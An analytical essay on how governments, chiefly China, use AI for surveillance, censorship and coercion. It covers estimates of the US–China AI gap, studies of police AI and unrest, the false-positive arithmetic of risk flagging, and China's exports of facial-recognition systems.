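# Assessing the threat of AI-enabled repression when rival states may build it

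## The question, the states involved and the terms needed

AI-enabled repression is a government's use of artificial intelligence to keep political control by watching, censoring, manipulating or coercing people. Several governments may soon have much stronger AI for this purpose, and writers disagree about which of them is the greatest danger. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the main danger is an autocracy taking the lead in AI, above all the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned of a government that its people could hardly overthrow and that might go on to dominate other countries. The magazine Current Affairs replied in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* that autocracy is an internal trait. On this view, a state's form of government does not show whether it threatens other countries, and analysts should judge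 that by how the state behaves beyond its borders.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, so the terms need some care.

### Powerful AI and the tools of repression

Powerful AI means AI that outperforms leading human experts in most fields, works on its own for long periods and runs in very many copies. The phrase comes from Amodei, who defines it more exactly as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface available to a person working at a computer. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can run robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, working separately or together, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026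 he thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further, and he claimed no certainty about the risks that would follow.

For repression, the number of AI copies a government can run probably matters as much as how intelligent they are. Governments that wanted to read everyone's letters usually had some clever officers, but not enough of them to do it.

Such a government has four kinds of tool. Surveillance reveals what people do and think. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recounts how state security agencies in Xinjiang, in western China, have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. Censorship stops people from speaking to one another or learning things, as when software deletes every post about a strike within seconds. Propaganda changes what people believe. For example, a chatbot that someone has talked to for years could nudge them towards the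 government's position. Physical coercion is the use or threat of force, such as armed drones breaking up a demonstration without any soldier having to agree to shoot.

Amodei's list is similar, but it leaves out censorship and adds strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" that tells a leader how to gain power. Such advice makes the other tools more effective, and it is also useful to governments that don't repress anyone. Amodei grants that some of the tools have legitimate defensive uses, and cites the drones that have helped defend Ukraine. Having a tool is therefore weak evidence of how a government will use it.

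### What a threat assessment contains

A threat assessment is a structured judgment of who could do what harm to whom, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. For example, an assessment might examine the claim that a government will use AI to find and jail protest organisers. The actor is the government or, more precisely, the agency that would do it. Capability includes cameras, files and police as well as AI models and chips. Intention is what the leaders want, which outsiders have to infer from past conduct and stated doctrine. The victims are the organisers and anyone the arrests deter from protesting. Likelihood needs a time limit, since "likely by 2030" and "likely eventually" are different claims. Severity is how many people suffer and how badly. Duration is how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

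How long repression lasts matters a great deal, but it is easy to forget. In its first year, harsh rule that will last ten years looks the same as harsh rule that will never end.

The seven parts help to show where Amodei and Current Affairs disagree. Amodei worries most about actors with the most access to AI, the most political power or an existing history of repression. Access and power belong under capability. A history of repression is evidence of intention, but mostly of intention towards people the government already rules. Current Affairs asks about intention towards foreigners.

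That difference comes down to who the victim is, and there are three candidates.

A state's own citizens are the most obvious potential victims. Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the CCP's use of AI. Other states come next, since the same technology helps with hacking and war. Anthropic gives the example of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model this capable first, the CCP would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure. The last group is humanity over the long run, including people not yet born, who might inherit a world dictatorship or a world of repressive blocs.

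A government can be much more dangerous to some people than to others. One that jails thousands of dissidents but leaves its neighbours alone is a grave danger to its citizens and a small one abroad, while one that respects its voters but bombs other countries is mainly a danger to foreigners. National security usually means protecting one's own country from harm, so an assessment based only on national security will give little or no weight to a prisoner in Xinjiang.

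### Who can build frontier AI, and how far apart they are

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. The United States and China are the two countries building models at or near that level as of late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found in data running to December 2025 that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023. According to Anthropic, China is the only other country with well-resourced laboratories trying to reach the frontier. China's best-known developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. They have released many of their models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A government with no AI industry can therefore get a capable model for its police.

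The lead is the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. Analysts usually estimate it from tests. The clearest account of the method comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI borrowed a technique from exam scoring. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each test task as a question with a difficulty δ, and it assumes that the chance of success is

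p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then compared the best American and Chinese models by release date. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the estimated American lead is about eight months.

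The same scores also show the gap in ability. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds of solving any given task, if the statistical model behind the scale holds.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar pattern when comparing open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private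 ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results deserve more trust. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, which made it harder to choose tests for a flattering result.

Estimates of China's lag have varied considerably. Epoch AI put the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is a rough guide to China's position, because Chinese models have been among the strongest open-weight ones. In July, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier.

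Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. It finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But the best American models were well ahead in tests of hacking skill. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing bodies, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate exercise on 41 browser flaws, the American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. A single figure for the American lead would hide these differences between skills.

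Some published figures give the gap as a percentage difference in performance rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages shrink as both sides approach full marks on a test, even if the stronger model would do far better on harder questions, so they are a poor substitute for a gap measured in months.

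The newest reports still disagree. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model had matched an earlier American one within 93 days, but trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index. A gap of roughly three to nine months seems a fair working range for December 2026, and the upper half fits the private tests better. These estimates cover only released models, and unreleased ones could make the true gap larger or smaller.

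The gap is much wider when measured by computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, produces 4% as much total processing performance as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures cover only Huawei's output, and Chinese laboratories use more than that. Anthropic reports that smugglers bring American chips into China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips that US export controls (legal limits on selling goods abroad) bar from sale to China. Anthropic competes with these firms and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in how the figures are presented.

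Adoption is harder to measure, and there seems to be no agreed figure for it. Anthropic thinks that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services. Chinese policy does favor adoption. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the country's AI+ Initiative aims to spread applications through industry and does not mention human-level AI. For domestic repression, adoption may be the most important measure. A police force gains little from an advanced model that it has not connected to its cameras and case files, and a model eight months old may be good enough to read private messages.

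Today's gap may also be a poor guide to how fast China would catch up if American laboratories slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If the American part is large, a slowdown in American laboratories would slow the Chinese ones too.

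### Data-centre hosts and AI companies

Some governments could use frontier AI without being able to build it. Amodei points to non-democratic countries that host large data centres, often built by companies from democracies. Such a government could seize the data centres and use the models running there for its own ends. It could not easily make the next generation of models, so he rates the danger below that from China.

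AI companies are actors too. They train the models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people a day. As Amodei says of his own industry, they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, so much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for them or would look very suspicious. A company could still use its products to manipulate its customers. It could also let a government use its models, in which case the assessment has to treat the company and the government together.

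### Two outcomes whose possibility is in dispute

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI could give a country something close to this. He imagines 100 million AI geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so a leader might keep pulling further ahead.

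Amodei is not sure that a country on the point of defeat could still protect itself by threatening to use nuclear weapons. He raises the possibility that AI could find a way to track missile submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, and that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment for retaliation.

Transformer disputes the idea on different grounds and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Its main evidence is that Chinese planners compare AI to electricity or the steam engine and are not organising a national dash for supremacy. This is good evidence about what Beijing intends, but we cannot learn much from it about what a very large lead would allow a state to do.

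The size of the lead is a better reason for doubt. The current lead is perhaps three to nine months, and Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months by 2028, but the comparison with swordsmen assumes 36. A shorter lead would be enough only if progress sped up so much that each month mattered far more than it does now.

Lasting repression is repressive rule that has blocked the usual ways of ending it, such as revolt, coup, defection and succession. It does not require dominance over other states, since several powers could hold one another in check while each represses its own population. Amodei thinks such regimes would be very hard to overthrow because the people under them would have no powerful AI of their own.

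Nobody has observed a government that rules with powerful AI, so the claim that one would be hard to overthrow rests on reasoning about how dictatorships fall. The claim also varies in strength. Amodei describes AI-enabled repression as extremely difficult to overthrow in one essay and writes of "potentially permanent" forms in another. A regime that takes forty years to fall is a catastrophe for the people who live under it, but for humanity over the long run it is a much smaller harm than a regime that never falls. Anyone who claims that a regime could be permanent has to explain what happens when the ruler dies and the heirs fight over who controls the AI.

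## What AI changes about repression inside a country

A ruler needs a great many people to follow dissidents and guard the main square. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and perhaps twice as many informers to watch 16 million people. ChinaFile's *The Police’s Strength Is Limited, but the People’s Strength Is Boundless* (2024) describes how local police in China still deputise volunteers to watch their fellow citizens, carry out traffic stops and settle disputes.

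The people who carry out repression can refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army sided with the protesters, and three days later the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead. A ruler who fears this may look for enforcers with fewer ties to the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

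Rulers are often badly informed as well. Frightened people pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, and local officials hide bad news from their superiors. A dictator may not find out how unpopular he is until mass protests begin.

So far, AI seems to have helped most with the shortage of people, a little with the risk of refusal and least with the lack of honest information.

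### From a camera to an arrest

Many Chinese cities run control systems called "city brains", which combine data from cameras, sensors and government records. Outsiders know a good deal about the one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, largely from *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, with money from the Human Rights Foundation. The report draws on Chinese procurement documents, company filings, state media and more than 100 job advertisements, as well as tests of how Chinese language models handle 200 politically sensitive images. Written sources like these show what officials ordered and boast about, but not how well the equipment works. The report also focuses on fields where change had been fast between 2023 and 2025, so its cases probably make Chinese government AI look more advanced than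 it is on average.

The process begins with collecting data. According to 2021 press reports, Pudong's system drew on at least 290,000 cameras. In a 2023 tender, Zhangjiang, a town in the district, listed its own inputs, which included 2,300 video feeds, home security equipment and magnetic door sensors for enforcing quarantine.

The software then matches what it detects with government records, for instance by comparing a face with a list of wanted people.

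The next step is deciding what deserves attention. Zhangjiang wanted algorithms to spot scenes such as badly parked cars, unlicensed street sellers and gathering crowds. Other designs score people. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from a university in Chongqing for assessing petitioners, people seeking redress from the government. The patent's signs of high risk include posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, going without steady work for over a year and staying indoors for a week. A patent only shows what its inventors would like to build, and outsiders don't seem to know how many of these designs the police use.

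Zhangjiang's platform raises an alarm when a crowd forms and can pass it up to the district. The tender did not specify which crowds should trigger an alarm. By 2019 the Pudong system was sharing more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

The last step is police action. In 2020 the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that a similar system in Hangzhou had identified a man on the street as a fugitive and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes.

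That was an easy case, because the police already knew whom they wanted. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at confirming a suspect's identity but far worse at picking out future troublemakers among millions of people with no record. The newest Chinese systems are supposed to do both.

### Doing the work with fewer people

China installed most of its camera network in the mid-2010s, at an estimated cost of 300 billion yuan. The old system could find a person automatically only if the police had a picture to search with. Otherwise, someone had to watch the footage. The Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) found that local governments are now adding language models and better image recognition. An officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching clips. The new cameras also send alerts about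 growing crowds, erratic driving or someone lingering by a bridge.

Olcott draws on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts. The budgets are small. The town of Yaodu in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour. In 12 tenders, budgets ranged from just under one million to about ten million yuan per district. Some local governments are short of money and have paid late or not at all. Others keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage.

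Even these small budgets may buy most of the benefit, because the state has already paid for the expensive part and a police force can keep its cameras and buy a better server. The first installations are mainly in crowded city districts and around government and military buildings, so most of the country probably still has the older equipment.

The authorities also use language models to do some of the reading. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its system, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their version could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Ryan and colleagues judge that these uses are still at an early stage. Prosecutors in Anhui province use an AI system for common cases such as theft and dangerous driving, and it reportedly cuts the time they spend reviewing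 a case by 50% to 70%.

Censorship is further along. Software from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance scans posts, images and video and deletes banned material within seconds. The Chinese government makes every platform responsible for policing its own users, so smaller companies have a reason to buy these tools from the large ones. Tencent's system can also check nicknames, group messages and announcements in workplace chat software.

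Even so, Chinese companies are still hiring human censors for their judgement. In ASPI's sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, employers want people with "political acumen" who can recognise satire, coded language and topics that are about to become sensitive. The usual pay is 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (roughly $420 to $840), which is low for office work in a big city. Part of the job is to report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them. These reports help improve the software that could do the censors' jobs, and Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer of them.

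Street-level surveillance shows the same mixture of people and AI. China has "grid workers", usually paid, who each watch a small neighbourhood and report what they see through an app. China Media Project found several patents for systems that would feed those reports into AI models. Huawei's system would work out exactly where a grid worker took a photograph. In these designs, AI makes grid workers more useful but does not replace them.

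*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of saved labour. It found that Chinese police agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and that a larger share of their staff held skilled desk jobs. If that pattern continues with language models, the number of people a government needs for repression could fall a long way before reaching zero.

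Cheaper labour also affects which laws a government can enforce. China's new Ethnic Unity Law applies inside the home, where it forbids parents to teach children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. Most commercial models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan, and companies have little reason to improve them, but ASPI found that the state is paying for minority-language models itself, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say and write.

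### Officials who might refuse

A smaller staff leaves fewer people who could refuse orders, but those who remain still matter. China's police have bought surveillance machines, and police in the city of Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres. But officers still make the arrests, and if a crowd grew large enough to threaten the government, people would have to decide whether to fire on it.

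For now, AI does more to supervise officials than to replace them. The Shanghai prosecutors' office has a model that reads case files and recommends what to do. If a prosecutor would rather drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or prefers probation when it recommends prison, the prosecutor has to explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a superior. Prosecutors can still be more lenient than the model recommends, but each such decision now takes extra effort and leaves a record.

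A cruder version has operated in Xinjiang, where the authorities used facial recognition and made residents install surveillance apps on their phones. A program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform used data about residents to flag some as dangerous. Early versions wrongly put people in the high-risk group, yet the police had orders to follow the program without question, so an officer who doubted that a neighbour was dangerous had no authority to act on the doubt.

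That falls far short of making an army unable to mutiny. Soldiers tend to refuse orders together, in front of a crowd, once they see others refusing. AI might help a ruler find unreliable officers before that moment by reading their messages and tracking whom they meet. But the Chinese evidence covers prosecutors and police, and we know very little about how the system would treat a general.

Automation also makes a government depend less on informers and more on engineers, and the company that maintains a police database may understand it better than the police do. iFlyTek, for example, developed Shanghai's main criminal case system and had put its language model into 89 courts, prosecutors' offices and other judicial bodies by October 2024. A few hundred engineers are easier to watch than 100,000 informers, but if they control the whole system, they could do far more damage by changing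 sides.

### What rulers can learn

Chinese leaders have long wanted AI to warn them of unrest. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) reports that the country's security chief briefed top leaders that year on using AI to predict threats to social order. Nine years later, the political scientist Minxin Pei told Olcott that the old surveillance system was still "reactive" and poor at understanding people the police were not already watching.

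One reason is the bureaucracy. ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and concluded that local governments had only partly coordinated their equipment purchases. The newest study of the problem, RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), examines how Chinese security officials and institutions understand "intelligentization", the official word for building AI into their work, and which problems they want it to solve. That approach is better suited to showing what officials hope for than to measuring how well the technology performs. RAND initiated the study itself and funded it with a donor's gift and its own investment income.

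Rinaldi and Mei's main finding is that AI serves as "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but he has not unified the fragmented agencies that carry it out. AI platforms are meant to let the centre see more without unifying the agencies. Rinaldi and Mei warn that this attempt to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones.

A 2022 scandal in Henan province shows how this can go wrong. During the pandemic, every Chinese resident had a health code on their phone, and a red code barred them from travelling. When several rural banks froze their customers' savings, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who trusted the data would have mistaken the banking scandal for a disease outbreak.

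Officials and suppliers can also mislead rulers. Officials told to show stability may report too few incidents, and those told to show vigilance may report too many. The companies that sell the systems have reasons to exaggerate what they can do. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes an exhibition in Beijing of cameras that, according to their makers, could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation".

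Stronger AI could get around some of this, because rulers with a model that reads private messages from every county would not have to rely on what county chiefs choose to report. But the model would still have to interpret messages from people who know that the state may be reading. Rulers most need to know what people would do if they stopped being afraid, and many people probably don't know that themselves.

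### The threshold dilemma

Any system that sorts people by risk needs a threshold, a score above which it flags someone. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also produces more false positives, harmless people wrongly flagged as threats. Raising it reduces false positives but lets more opponents go undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Police who detain harmless people make enemies of them and their families, while the opponents they miss go on organising.

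The dilemma is worst when the people the government is looking for are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising protests, and a system detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 organisers and 99,990 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be organisers.

The reason is easier to see with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

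Before any flag, the odds that a given resident is an organiser are 1 to 9,999. A flag is strong evidence, multiplying those odds by 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01), but it only raises them to about 1 to 105.

If an officer needs an hour to check each flag, the whole list would keep about 50 officers busy for a year. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as a trap, because a government that acts on flags without human checks will punish many harmless people, but adding those checks loses the speed of automation. Hong Kong's police have chosen human checks, at least officially. They switched on facial recognition across their camera network in November 2026 and said that officers would review whatever it flags, according to Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

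Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power" can change the arithmetic of rare events. That seems too strong, because a state can use processing power to run a second review. Suppose another AI model reviews the file of each person on the list, keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 99% of the false ones. About 903 organisers and 1,000 other people remain, so 47% of the remaining flags are correct. One officer could check them all in a year. The table compares this with a less helpful second review.

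| System | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system alone | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| With a second review that clears 99% of false flags | about 903 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| With a second review that clears half of false flags | about 903 | 49,995 | 1.8% |

The 47% figure assumes, above all, that the two systems make independent errors. In practice, both may wrongly flag the same people. A labour lawyer who talks to organisers every day looks like an organiser in both the phone records and the messages. If many of the false flags are people like that, the second model will clear far fewer than 99% of them, and the result will be closer to the bottom row. Governments can reduce these shared errors by giving the second model different information, so the real figure probably lies between 47% and the one in the bottom row.

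The example also assumes that the police know their error rates. They would need a reliable list of organisers to measure these, and with such a list they would have little need for the system. It assumes that organisers don't adapt, but real ones leave their phones at home and invent code words. It also treats organisers as a fixed group, but a protest that spreads without leaders may have very few of them.

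How much false positives hurt a government depends on who is wrongly flagged and what the government does to them. Arresting a hundred thousand people by mistake would cause a crisis in most cities, but sending them warning messages might not. In Xinjiang the authorities tolerated mistakes about Uyghurs, probably because a small minority's anger could not threaten the national government. The dilemma may therefore give the least protection to people the majority does not care about.

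A surveillance system that works badly can still frighten many people into censoring themselves if they believe the state sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They think the bluff fails once people have seen the system make enough mistakes.

China's pandemic controls are Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence. The health codes sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal, and resentment built up. In November 2022, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On December 7 the government dropped many of its restrictions, while the police detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

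Surveillance certainly failed to prevent the protests. It is less clear that the thresholds were to blame, since nearly three years of lockdowns would have angered people however accurate the codes were. The police were also effective at finding protesters afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that they traced even people who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, and visited them at home to warn them off, a risk that anyone planning to join the next protest now has to consider.

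### Whether police AI reduces unrest

Beraja and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure the effect. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database built on news reports. They then searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial recognition companies.

Police buy more surveillance where they expect trouble, and they bought considerably more in the quarter after unrest. Places with a lot of AI might therefore have a lot of protests even if the AI worked perfectly, so simply comparing these two sets of figures would be misleading.

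The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which the police can't control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where the police had built up more AI by the previous quarter. AI bought by public bodies outside security, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. That makes it harder to argue that unrest was lower simply because places with more AI were richer or more modern.

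The study also found a feedback loop. Within two years of receiving its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. The researchers call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which spending on repression funds innovation, which in turn strengthens repression.

There are several reasons for caution. Although weather is close to random, police purchases of AI are not, and forces that buy more of it may also be stricter in ways the data do not show. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of security AI contracts in Xinjiang. The technology studied was facial recognition from the 2010s. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

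More recent counts of protests seem to suggest the opposite. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites protest records from the China Dissent Monitor, which show incidents still rising as digital control has deepened. The paper argues that this is because surveillance makes organising harder but does nothing about unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water.

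Both findings could be true, since police AI may prevent some protests while a weak economy causes more. For a forecast, the study of police purchases is better evidence of what the technology does, but the rising count shows that the effect has not been large enough to stop people from protesting.

*AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and names AI as a main reason for the country's growing safety. This official account is less helpful because a single national figure cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that year.

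AI may also help people resist repression. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) argues that the same technologies give citizens new ways to organise and expose corruption. In Hungary, revelations about corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced their leaders from office.

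These cases mostly involve phones and social media, so they are weak evidence about AI. Opponents in all three countries could also reach a large audience, which is much harder in China. Governments seem to be gaining ground overall. On Feldstein and Joshi's own index of digital repression, the average country's score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They think AI is a big part of the reason, although the index also covers older methods such as internet shutdowns.

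China's leaders seem to worry about what citizens could do with AI. In *2026*, a post on a translation blog, Cowhig (2026) covers warnings from the Ministry of State Security, including one that AI could produce persuasive, human-sounding speech so cheaply that it threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. But national standards require companies to screen their training data and to test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, so a dissident who asks a Chinese chatbot for help is using a product the state has already shaped. Models that people download and run privately are harder to control, but few protesters are likely to have the equipment to run the best ones.

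### How far this supports a forecast of lasting repression

The evidence on the four usual ways out of repressive rule (revolt, coup, defection and succession) is very uneven. On revolt, one good study shows that police AI reduces local unrest, but one large protest movement happened anyway. The evidence on defection comes from Shanghai's prosecutors and their approval forms. There is almost no evidence on coups or succession.

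The evidence suggests that repression is getting cheaper and reaching more of daily life, and that people who protest are easier to find afterwards. It does not show that any government has become impossible to remove.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach", and they are right that no threshold eliminates both false positives and false negatives. But a regime that makes many errors can still survive if its opponents stay scattered and its soldiers stay loyal. The Soviet Union lasted for almost 70 years with paper files and informers who often lied.

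The systems studied so far are also much weaker than powerful AI as Amodei defines it. With millions of copies of such an AI, a government could give every flagged person the attention it now gives a few known dissidents, and it would need few human censors. The shortage of staff would probably ease before the government's information improved much, because frightened people would still hide what they think.

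Repression needs people who are willing to use force, and this limit is the hardest to predict. Three developments would make lasting repression more likely than it looks today. Chinese police might start to operate without grid workers and human reviewers. Governments might use AI to judge the loyalty of their own officers and soldiers, and to act on the result. Most seriously, they might send armed machines instead of soldiers against crowds.

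## How repression reaches people in other countries

A government can help another government control its people, for instance by selling it cameras or training its police. It can also pursue its own critics after they move abroad. A government that buys cameras decides for itself whom to watch, but the country where an exile lives may not even know that foreign agents are reading the exile's messages. Neither kind of repression requires military dominance, and many weaker states pursue exiles.

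AI models are a newer channel. A model can carry its developer's political restrictions to anyone who downloads it, and any government can ask one to write propaganda for foreign readers.

### Who buys facial recognition, and from whom

The economists who studied Chinese police purchases have also assembled the best data on equipment sales. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company websites and news reports for foreign sales of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. Software picked out the buyer and seller, and research assistants checked the results. They found 1,636 deals between sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Chinese companies had customers in 83 of the 100 largest economies, compared with 57 for American companies.

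China exports a great deal of everything, so the raw count doesn't show that it specialises in surveillance. The researchers therefore compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics:

China's advantage = (A − F for China) − (A − F for other exporters)

The researchers compared the chance that an exporter sells surveillance AI to a given country with the chance that it sells that country goods in another frontier category, adjusting both for distance and the size of the two economies. China is 11.8 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI than the other goods, while other exporters are 35.6 points less likely. This gives China an advantage of 47.4 points, the largest of any country.

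F comes from official trade records, but A comes from deals that somebody chose to publicise, so the method will exaggerate China's advantage if Chinese companies publicise their sales more than others do. Beraja and colleagues worried that American companies might keep quiet about selling to dictators, so they repeated the comparison without the United States and got very similar results. That doesn't rule out European or Israeli companies keeping quiet about such sales.

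China's sales also lean towards less democratic buyers, a pattern not found in American sales. Beraja and colleagues used a standard scale of political institutions to group autocracies with weak democracies. They found that, compared with China's other frontier exports, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to these countries than to strong democracies. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 42 points. It hardly changes after accounting for Chinese aid, so aid to friendly governments doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

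But these governments buy most of their surveillance AI from companies outside China. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data had 8.5 deals with foreign suppliers, of which 2.2 were with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. Almost two thirds were with companies from other countries. A ban on Chinese exports would send some of these customers to other sellers.

### Whether sellers spread repression or buyers seek it

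The timing of purchases suggests that demand from the buying governments starts the process. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest at home. If Chinese sellers were pushing it onto governments with little interest, sales would be expected to follow Beijing's commercial and diplomatic plans instead. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that purchases were already rising before the unrest, and no similar pattern for other frontier goods or among strong democracies.

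That suggests governments buy surveillance cameras when they fear unrest. The evidence is a little less clear than it sounds, because the measure of unrest comes from an automated database of news reports and includes events such as threats, coercion and investigations. One of the sample headlines is about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning protests. Some of the "unrest" is therefore repression by the government that is buying the cameras. This makes it harder to say whether protests or crackdowns come before the purchase, but in either case the demand comes from the buyer.

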